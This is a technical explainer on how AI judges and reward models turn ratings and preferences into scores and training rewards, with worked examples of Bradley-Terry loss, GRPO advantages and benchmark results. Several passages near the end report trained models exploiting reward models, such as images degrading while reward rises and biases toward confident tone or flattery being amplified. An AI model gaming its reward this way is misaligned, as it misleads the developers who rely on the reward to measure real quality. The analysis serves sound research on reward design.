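Sood tested the curve on 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored, using GPT-5's scores as the trusted standard. The test therefore shows how well GPT-4.1-nano predicts a stronger judge's judgments, not people's. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the answers a score of 0.85, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. When neither judge tied a pair of answers, they preferred the same one 73.6% of the time. But the curve's Brier score was 0.223, not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

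Those pairs included answers to different prompts, but Sood also compared 49 pairs in which both answers were to the same prompt. GPT-4.1-nano rated 23 of them as ties and agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26 (84.6%). However, 18 of those 26 included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful model, and GPT-4.1-nano agreed with GPT-5 on all 18. It agreed on four of the remaining eight, no better than chance. This small sample gives little reason to trust GPT-4.1-nano on close pairs.

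The curve also has to fit the pairs it will be used on. If the labelled sample contains mostly factual questions and the full set contains mostly creative writing, the same margin may mean a different chance of winning. Sood suggests letting the curve depend on the topic or the length of the answer, which requires more labels. The error bars on the win rate should also include uncertainty about the curve.

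### When more than one rating is defensible

These corrections assume that the human ratings are a sound standard. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption when a rater considers several ratings reasonable. A sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but most rating tasks make people choose one option.

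Suppose ten people judge whether two comments are toxic, and for each comment two answer yes and eight answer no. For the first comment, the eight think either answer is defensible but choose no when they have to pick. For the second, they think only no is defensible. The recorded answers are identical, but all ten would accept "toxic" for the first comment and only two would for the second. A website that removes anything most people could reasonably call toxic should remove only the first.

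Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information can't be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several options apply. They propose asking each rater for a response set, which is every option the rater considers reasonable. The judge also gives a response set, and the developer compares how often people and the judge include each option.

The problem is worse when people and judges settle unclear cases differently. If both would accept either answer, but people choose "no" and the judge chooses "yes", a forced choice makes them appear to disagree. Judges also differ from each other in how often they would accept both answers. When judges rating the fluency of summaries chose the negative option, they would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the judge.

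The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small ranked as the best judge of toxicity when measured with response sets but second worst when measured with forced choices.

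These figures depend on how often human raters would also have accepted another option. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume this rate, and they varied it. Forced choices were most harmful when the rate was high. When it was below about 20–30%, one measure that compares the full distribution of human choices with the judge's did nearly as well as response sets.

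The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and explain exactly when to use it. If forced-choice ratings already exist, a developer can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings for a small sample of items. In the simulations, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as response sets for every item. The method applies only to scales with separate options, not to continuous scores.

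### What can calibration repair?

Suppose people rate four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a judge rates them 5, 6, 7 and 8. The judge scores most of the answers too high and spaces the scores too closely. Doubling each of its scores and subtracting 8 reproduces the human ratings exactly. This kind of correction can fix scores that are too high, too low, too spread out or too close together, if the same error applies to all the answers.

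Calibration can't fix a wrong order. Suppose people score two answers to the same prompt 8 and 6, but the judge scores them 6 and 7. Any correction that keeps the judge's scores in the same order will still put the worse answer first. One that reversed 6 and 7 would also reverse them on prompts where the judge had the order right. Calibration therefore does little to help a developer pick the best of several answers. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's scores were much less accurate within a prompt than across prompts.

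Changing how the answers rank requires information beyond their scores, such as their lengths if the judge overrates long ones. When the cause of the error is unknown, the developer needs a different judge or a new judgment of the same answers, such as a direct comparison.

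## How does the rating format shape a trained reward model?

A developer can change an AI judge's rating format by editing its prompt. A reward model instead learns from labels that people or AI judges have already given, so the format of those labels limits what its scores can mean. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the reward r.

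### Regression and the Bradley-Terry loss

Training means adjusting the model to lower a loss, which is a measure of its error. If the labels are ratings, the usual method is regression:

regression loss = (r − rating)²

If the labels are preferences, the usual method is the Bradley-Terry loss:

Bradley-Terry loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The sigmoid is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

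Now add a constant b to the reward of every answer to one prompt:

(r_chosen + b) − (r_rejected + b) = r_chosen − r_rejected

When a reward model is trained on preferences between answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to the rewards of all those answers doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The constant can be different for every prompt, so if a poem gets a reward of 3 and an answer about taxes gets 1, that difference isn't evidence that the poem is better. The trained model's constant for each prompt comes from the starting weights and from how the network generalises, and the labels don't constrain it. Regression on ratings does constrain it, because adding 1 to a correct prediction raises its loss from 0 to 1.

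*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes regression and Bradley-Terry reward models trained at Nvidia. The regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings it was trained on. The best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to have been chosen as rejected. A developer can therefore use the regression model to discard every answer below a fixed score, but the Bradley-Terry model is suitable only for ranking answers to the same prompt.

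Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that training on these comparisons produced better reward models than training on same-prompt comparisons. However, an existing reward model supplied the labels, and people may find it much harder to judge whether a good poem is better than a good answer about taxes.

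### What a label keeps and loses

Suppose a rater scores three answers to one prompt on a 0–5 scale, giving A a 5, B a 4 and C a 1. Converting these ratings to preferences gives A over B, B over C and A over C, which loses the information that B is nearly as good as A. The table shows the total Bradley-Terry loss on the three pairs for different sets of rewards.

| Rewards for A, B and C | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | Total loss |
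|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 5, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 10, 6, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.04 |

The rater's own scores do no better than a version in which B is nearly as bad as C. Evenly spaced scores do better than either, and stretching the scale does better still. The problem is milder with thousands of labels, because the model learns from raters' disagreements about close pairs that those gaps are small.

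Ratings show how much better one answer is than another, but they also depend on how strict the rater is. If one rater gives three answers 5, 4 and 1, a stricter rater might give them 4, 3 and 0. The two raters' preferences would be identical, but a model trained by regression on the stricter ratings would learn to score every answer one point lower. If the stricter rater happened to rate all the poems, the model could learn that poems are worse than other answers.

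A third method is regression on the difference between two ratings. The differences here are 1, 3 and 4 for both raters, so this method keeps the gaps between answers and removes each rater's severity, as long as one rater scored all the answers to a prompt. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed when it beats ordinary regression. They assume that each rating is the sum of a part the model can learn and a part that depends only on the prompt. Taking differences removes the error from the second part, but it can also make the estimates noisier. For linear models, they prove that neither method is always better for this reason.

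Training a reward model on differences between ratings has two drawbacks. Subtracting one rating from another adds their noise, and the differences contain little information about a feature that hardly varies within a prompt. If all the answers to each prompt are about equally long, for example, the effect of length is almost impossible to estimate from their differences. Ordinary regression can estimate it by comparing answers across prompts, but only if rating severity doesn't also vary between prompts.

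### Ratings and preferences from the same people

Most datasets contain either ratings or preferences, so comparing the two training methods usually means using different prompts and answers as well. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same answers. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on several five-point scales, including helpfulness. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

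Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart and pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the preference between them (0.90). But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the averaged preference still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. The correlation may be weaker in other datasets, because here the same people rated both answers just before comparing them.

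The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in several ways and tested the results on RewardBench.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, ignoring the strength of preference | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a required margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Regression, then the multiplied loss | 93.7% |
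| Regression, then the multiplied loss on pairs made from the ratings | 92.9% |

Training on ratings and training on preferences worked about equally well once the loss used the strength of each preference. Combining them worked better. The last row suggests that the gain came from new information in the preferences, not just from a second round of training, since turning the old ratings into pairs added nothing. Pushing the model's weights further in the direction the second round had moved them raised the score to 94.1%. Reversing the order, with preferences first and ratings second, gave only 92.2%.

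These gaps are small. With 2,985 test pairs, a score of 93% has a standard error of about half a point, and the researchers also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report. The regression model also seems to have trained on more answers, since the researchers filtered only the preferences. The experiment supports collecting both kinds of label where the budget allows, but it gives no strong reason to prefer one over the other.

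### Learning from "slightly better"

Developers often collect graded preferences and then discard the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four strengths of preference, treated the top two as the same and dropped the comparisons rated at the lower two.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the grades, with m set to 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better and much better:

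margin loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose people rate one answer much better than another, and the model already scores it 1 point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss is still 0.69 when the lead reaches 3 points, so training keeps widening the gap between answers that the model already ranks correctly. The scaled loss mainly increases the penalty for mistakes on clear-cut pairs.

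Liu and colleagues instead read a grade as a share of the population. If "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the first answer, then z = 0.75 in this loss:

loss = −z × log sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − z) × log sigmoid(r₂ − r₁)

If "slightly better" stands for a 75% probability of being preferred, the training loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 75%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1 between the two responses. A tie stands for 50% (z = 0.5), so its target gap is 0, while a preference with no stated strength has no target gap. The researchers suggest telling annotators explicitly that "slightly better" means 75%.

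They tested the idea with two small models and with labels simulated from a larger reward model. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option accounted for nearly all the gain from offering more options. On held-out data similar to the training set, the choice of labels changed accuracy by about half a point at most.

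The simulation probably overstates the benefit of finer labels. When the larger model gave an answer a 60% chance of winning, the two-option label was drawn at random with those odds, so it was wrong 40% of the time. With three options, the label for the same pair was a tie 80% of the time and the right winner 20% of the time, and never the wrong one. Real annotators don't pick winners at random, and their "slightly better" ratings may not average out to any fixed share of the population.

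A second experiment kept the number of labels at 32,768 and varied how many were ties. When three-quarters of the labels were ties, RewardBench accuracy was 77.5% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma, close to the 76.6% and 83.2% without ties. Ties are therefore worth keeping, although Wang and colleagues dropped pairs whose average preference was zero. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same reward.

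Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that all these methods depend on numbers someone picked by hand, such as a margin of 3 or a share of 75%. Their method learns the numbers along with the reward model. It treats the reward gap as a position on a line that thresholds divide into labels:

P(label) = sigmoid(upper threshold − gap) − sigmoid(lower threshold − gap)

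Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 1 to 3 and "better" covers 3 to 5. For a pair with a gap of 2, the model assigns a probability of 46% to "slightly better", 22% to "better", 5% to "much better", 22% to "about the same", and 5% to a preference for the other answer. If annotators use "much better" freely, training lowers the threshold for that label.

The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two sets of human preferences. They tested the trained models on RewardBench and on *RM-Bench* (2024), which checks whether a reward model's scores reflect subtle errors rather than style. The best version of their method, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, beat all three hand-set methods in 7 of 12 cases. On average, it scored about two points higher than the best hand-set method on RewardBench and about one point higher on RM-Bench.

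These results weaken some of the earlier conclusions. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six cases on RewardBench, as Wang and colleagues had found, but in only two of six on RM-Bench. Hand-set probabilities, the approach closest to Liu and colleagues', had the lowest average of the three on both benchmarks. The simulated gains may therefore not carry over to ordinary human labels, but this doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' theory, because nobody had told these annotators what share of people each label stood for.

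Afsharrad and colleagues' model made 282 mistakes, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and this count doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. They also report that its mistakes were much milder. When it ranked the wrong answer first, the average gap between the two answers' rewards was 0.5 instead of 3.8. But their method penalises large thresholds, which probably keeps all its rewards closer together, and the ordinary loss has nothing that does this. The two gaps may therefore be equally large relative to each model's scale.

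### Reward models that write before they score

A generative reward model retains the language model's ability to write, so it can produce a written assessment followed by a score or a choice. It resembles an AI judge that writes explanations, but developers have trained it specifically for judging. Its assessments vary between samples, so a developer can sample several and average their scores. A scalar reward model only outputs a number, which is the same each time.

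Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two answers in writing by imitating human explanations. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, below every scalar model they trained. Training it to name only the better answer, without an explanation, raised the score to 90.0%.

Reinforcement learning has worked better. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) reward the model for correct verdicts without restricting the reasoning it writes. Their 70-billion-parameter model scored 93.3% on RewardBench after training on 22,000 artificial answer pairs. They made most of the bad answers by having a language model alter the prompt and then answer the altered version.

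The pairwise and pointwise versions were trained on the same pairs of answers. The pairwise version reads both answers and picks one. The pointwise version reads one answer and scores it from 0 to 10. It is rewarded if the better answer of the pair gets the higher score, so it learns to score without seeing a human rating. The table shows results on pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives half credit for a tie or for being right in only one order of the answers.

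| Size and version | Fully correct | Order flips or ties | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, pairwise | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 70B, pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise version is better under their strict measure, which requires a pairwise model to be right in both orders. The advantage disappears when undecided pairs get half credit, because the pointwise version is mainly better at avoiding undecided results. On the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, with half credit, the pointwise version scores about three points higher at the smaller model size, and the pairwise version scores about two points higher at the larger.

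In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model, to write its own criteria for each prompt, assess the answers against them and score each answer from 1 to 10. They call it pointwise because every answer gets a score. But the model reads all the answers to a prompt together, so its results are not evidence for scoring answers separately.

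They compared it with scalar models built from the same base model and compatible data.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Human preferences | Checkable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Scalar, pairwise | 87.1% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one sample | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples, filtered | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

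With one sample, the generative model's lead comes entirely from RMB, another collection of ranked answers. Without that benchmark it would average 70.2%, less than either scalar model. Its advantage is that it improves with extra samples. Adding up 32 scores gives a much finer scale than 1 to 10, and each sample can apply different criteria. The result in the last row also relies on a second model, a scalar one built from the same 27-billion-parameter base, to discard the half of the assessments that look least reliable. This method requires 32 written assessments, while a scalar model needs a single pass, and the scalar models still did better on checkable answers.

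*IRPM* (2026) trains a pointwise model from preferences by sampling several scores for each answer in a pair and comparing each score with all of the other answer's scores. If the better answer gets 8, 7 and 6 and the worse one gets 7, 5 and 4, the 8 is higher than all three of the worse answer's scores and the 6 is higher than only two, so training can favour the assessment that led to the 8. *CE-RM* (2026) applies one set of criteria to all the answers to a prompt. Its 4-billion-parameter pointwise model beat larger generative models overall, with its clearest leads on benchmarks that have many answers per prompt.

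For video, the best pairwise judge in *WorldReasonBench* (2026) still beat every pointwise judge, agreeing with people on 74.4% of pairs, excluding ties. The paper nevertheless recommends pointwise scores for training reward models because they are "calibrated". Its evidence is a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, which measures agreement on order rather than calibration.

### Do benchmark scores predict better trained models?

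Nearly all the evidence so far is benchmark accuracy. Like a preference recorded without its strength, accuracy doesn't measure how much better one answer is rated than the other. A reward model that scores the right answer 0.01 above the wrong one gets the same credit as a model that scores it 5 above.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that partly corrects this. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Outside the ties section, the reward model must rank one good answer above three bad ones. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from having to get three comparisons right, since a model that gets each pair right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only 73% of the time.

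The ties section uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, so "red" shouldn't outscore "green" by more than "green" outscores "brown".

The benchmark predicts best-of-N selection well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. *RM-Bench* also reports that higher-scoring reward models choose better answers in coding and mathematics. Best-of-N selection is the use most similar to the benchmark, because both only require ranking answers to one prompt.

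When a reward model is used to train another model, a higher benchmark score doesn't always lead to a better result. Malik and colleagues tested this with 17 reward models. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they were mismatched with the model being trained. The two either came from different starting models or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

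Other studies have found the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), larger reward models generally produced better trained models, but reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always do so. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. One kept improving it, while the other made it much worse even as the reward kept rising.

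A reward-model benchmark can better predict training results when it is closer to the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained models with 17 reward models and compared the results with two benchmarks. Scores on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports a higher correlation with the results of trained models than other benchmarks do. In both cases, the benchmark's developers also chose the tests it had to predict, which may have favoured it.

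The near tie between ratings and preferences in Wang and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show which would train the better model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of the reward model at the top of a leaderboard, starting from the model they intend to train, rather than download that reward model. A developer choosing between label formats could build a reward model this way with each format, use each in a short training run, and compare the resulting models.

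## What happens when the rating becomes the reward in training?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write answers like the ones that received high rewards. In RLAIF, those rewards come from an AI judge. The judge either scores each new answer during training or provides verdicts used to train a reward model, which then scores the answers.

### From a judge's verdict to a trained model

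*Constitutional AI* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, is the best-known early example of using an AI judge's ratings to train a reward model. One model wrote two answers to a prompt meant to provoke harmful output. A second model read both answers and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful one, and chose (A) or (B). The researchers took the probabilities the second model assigned to the two letters, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used them as labels for the reward model. They trained it on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

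Soft labels, such as 70% for A, worked much better than hard labels, which record only that A won. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a 60% label trains the model toward a reward gap of 0.4 between the two answers, an 80% label toward 1.4 and a 99% label toward 4.6. A hard label trains it to widen the gap without limit.

Extreme labels became a problem when the judge reasoned before choosing. Its reasoning usually named the winner, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. Limiting the labels to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more. Under the tighter limit, nearly every label must have been either 40% or 60%, so the labels recorded little more than which answer won and set a small target gap between the two. The researchers based these conclusions on the general quality of the answers and give no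 scores.

They also found that too much training made the model harsh, or made it add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI labels could replace human ones. Their judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, compared each pair of answers in both orders, and they averaged the probabilities to reduce position bias. They trained a reward model on these soft labels, then used it to score a smaller model's answers during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

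Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model. They had a small PaLM 2 model rate each new answer from 1 to 10, calculated the expected score from its probabilities, and used that score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, as the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a model trained with a reward model that had learned from a same-size judge's comparisons.

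That result doesn't show that scores make better rewards than comparisons, because the direct version both replaced comparisons with scores and removed the separate reward model. A reward model learns from answers that the starting model wrote, and these become less representative of the model's current answers as training changes it. A judge that rates new answers directly doesn't have this problem, whatever format it uses.

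### How group-relative training uses scores

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that answer, and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

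| Scores for four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 84, 85, 85, 86 | 85 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 20, 50, 50, 80 | 50 | 21.2 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

The model learns nothing from the first group, even if one answer is slightly better. Developers add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Ties are therefore wasteful in training, because the developer generates and scores the answers but gets no update from them. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's printed scores tied on 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt.

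The last two groups produce identical advantages, although the scores are one point apart in one group and 30 points apart in the other. If the judge's scores vary by a point when the prompt is reworded, the difference between 84 and 86 may be noise, yet it changes the model as much as the difference between 20 and 80.

Some judge errors that matter in evaluation have no effect in GRPO training. A judge that scores every answer 10 points too high gives the same advantages as an accurate one, and so does a judge that compresses the differences between scores by a constant factor. The rating format has to separate answers to the same prompt, but it matters much less whether a judge's 7 means the same thing as a person's 7. The range of the judge's scores does matter if the developer adds them to another reward, such as a bonus for correct formatting, because the range then determines how much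 the scores count in the total.

A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the last two groups are then −1, 0, 0, 1 and −30, 0, 0, 30, so large differences count for more.

### Replacing scores with win rates

A developer can instead have the judge compare every pair of answers in a group and use each answer's win rate as its reward:

win rate = comparisons won / (answers in the group − 1)

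In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, on scores from reward models. They argue that reward models give similar images nearly equal scores, and that GRPO, the training algorithm, then magnifies the differences. Training on scores from a reward model called HPSv2 made the images oversaturated, and their quality collapsed at around step 160 while the reward kept rising. Training on scores from another reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark.

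The table shows how well the trained models followed prompts on the researchers' own benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 |

Direct comparisons beat the best separate scores by 5.84 points, but converting those scores to win rates gained only 0.70. The other 5.14 points came with a switch to UnifiedReward-Think, a reward model that reasons before choosing between two images, so they could be due to the comparison, the reasoning or a better reward model. Converting the scores also noticeably reduced the drift towards dark images, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that relative rewards make training more stable.

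Win rates don't stop GRPO from magnifying small gaps. For scores of 84, 85, 85 and 86, counting a tie as half a win, the win rates are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. GRPO turns these into −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, exactly as before. What win rates do is limit the effect of an outlier:

| Scores | Advantages from scores | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 84, 85, 86 | −1.73, 0.54, 0.58, 0.61 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

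A model trained on scores mainly learns to avoid the bad answer, while one trained on win rates also learns to prefer the 86 to the 84, which helps only if that difference is real. Win rates also limit the advantage of the best answer. In a group of eight, a single very high score can have an advantage of 2.65, but first place in a complete ranking gets only 1.53. This may be why win rates slowed the drift, since an image that exploited the reward model unusually well could no longer get such a large advantage.

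Wang and colleagues also reversed a random 10% of the comparisons during training. The benchmark score fell only to 67.92, well above the result for separate scores. Random reversals imitate the noise between reruns, but they don't test what happens when a judge consistently prefers a particular style.

Comparing images takes longer than scoring them separately, and the gap widens as the group grows. With eight images per group, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step with comparisons and 3 seconds with separate scores. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds with comparisons and 5 with separate scores.

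### Scores and comparisons in text training

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reward for training a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write research reports using web searches. The model wrote eight reports per prompt, and a larger Qwen model judged them. The rewards included separate scores, comparisons of every pair, and a knockout tournament. In the tournament, reports met in random pairs, and each winner earned a point and moved on to the next round, for a total of seven comparisons. A good report that met the best one in the first round got no points, so the researchers repeated the tournament with new pairings and added up the points.

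| Reward | Score after one pass through the prompts | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Separate scores for each criterion | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Separate scores, each standardised within the group | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Every pair compared | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Three tournaments | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four tournaments | 46.33 | 55.04 |

The untrained model scored 32.13, so the model trained on one overall score lost all its progress in the second pass. Comparing every pair of answers worked better than any kind of separate score after one pass. After two, it was level with separate scores that the researchers had standardised criterion by criterion, which keeps a criterion with widely varying scores from outweighing the others. How a developer combines scores can therefore matter as much as whether the judge compares answers.

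The advantage of tournaments is less certain than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament designs, with results ranging from 41.17 to 52.28 after one pass and from 46.04 to 55.09 after two. The best number of tournaments changed between the two passes. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of this variation is probably chance, and trying ten designs gave tournaments more chances to do well than any one alternative had. The lead over the strongest alternative, the standardised scores, is 4.38 points. The abstract gives it as 4.52, which is the lead over comparing every pair.

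The same Qwen model that supplied the rewards also judged the final reports. A model that had learned to exploit that judge would look better than it was, and the experiment had no human ratings to reveal this. Yang and colleagues say the method also worked with another judge and another starting model.

Training took 88.6 hours when every pair was compared, 67.8 hours with three tournaments, and 11.5 hours with separate scores. The number of calls explains only part of the difference, since a single tournament used seven calls per prompt and still took 59.7 hours. Each comparison call has to read two long reports, and later tournament rounds have to wait for earlier ones.

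Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, did not clearly improve on ordinary GRPO here. With one overall score, it was worse after one pass (35.95 against 38.60) and better after two (37.38 against 32.14). With separate scores for each criterion, it was worse after both passes. So magnifying small gaps is probably not the only weakness of separate scores.

*GOPO* (2026) keeps an existing reward model but uses only the rank of each answer, similar to how *Pref-GRPO* converted scores to win rates. On text, models trained this way got higher rewards than models trained with GRPO and reached better benchmark scores at earlier checkpoints. The benchmark result is more informative because a higher reward can also come from exploiting the reward model.

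Another compromise is to train the reward model on comparisons but have it score each answer separately. *Think Before You Score* (2026) does this for images, and *CE-RM* does it for text. Using this kind of reward model to train another model takes one call per answer. *Think Before You Score* also argues against comparing only some of the pairs, because an answer's reward then depends on which other answers it was compared with.

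### Checklists against one overall score

A checklist gives the judge more guidance than a request for a score alone. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. A typical rubric had seven or eight items, such as stating a safe dose or explaining why a partial correction is safer. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

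Gunjal and colleagues used the rubrics in two ways. In one, the judge answered yes or no for each item, and a program added up the weighted answers. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. The single score with the rubric worked best overall. Compared with a 1–10 score given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They describe the weighted checklist as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

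A further experiment held the format fixed and changed what the judge read. The scores are for 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| What the judge read before giving a 1–10 score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

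The judge gave the same kind of score in every row, so the gains came from the information in the rubric, not from a different response format. The rubrics also reduced the advantage of large judges. Models trained with judges of different sizes scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them.

The multiple-choice results are more reliable evidence than the HealthBench results because the questions have known answers. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and judged the final answers. The benchmark also uses rubrics, which may favour a model trained on rubrics.

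Yang and colleagues found the opposite for research reports, where separate scores for each criterion beat one overall score after both passes. The two experiments differ in the task, the judge and how the researchers combined the items, so neither is enough to establish which approach is better.

### How a small bias becomes a target

Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for a confident tone. If two models are equally confident, their averages rise by the same amount and an evaluation still ranks them correctly. During training, however, a model may write four equally good answers, only one of them in a confident tone. If the scores are 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.3, the normalized advantages are −0.58 for each of the first three answers and 1.73 for the confident one, the same as if the scores were 4, 4, 4 and 5, and every such group pushes the model towards a confident tone.

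Random errors don't accumulate in this way, because they favour different answers each time. Position bias adds noise but should also be fairly harmless in this respect, because the model can't control where its answer appears in the judge's prompt. The model can, however, exploit biases related to length, tone and flattery by changing how it writes its answers.

A judge that printed whole numbers would give all four answers a 7, and the model would learn nothing from the group. With an expected score, the same small preference produces a full-sized update, whether or not it reflects a real difference between the answers. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

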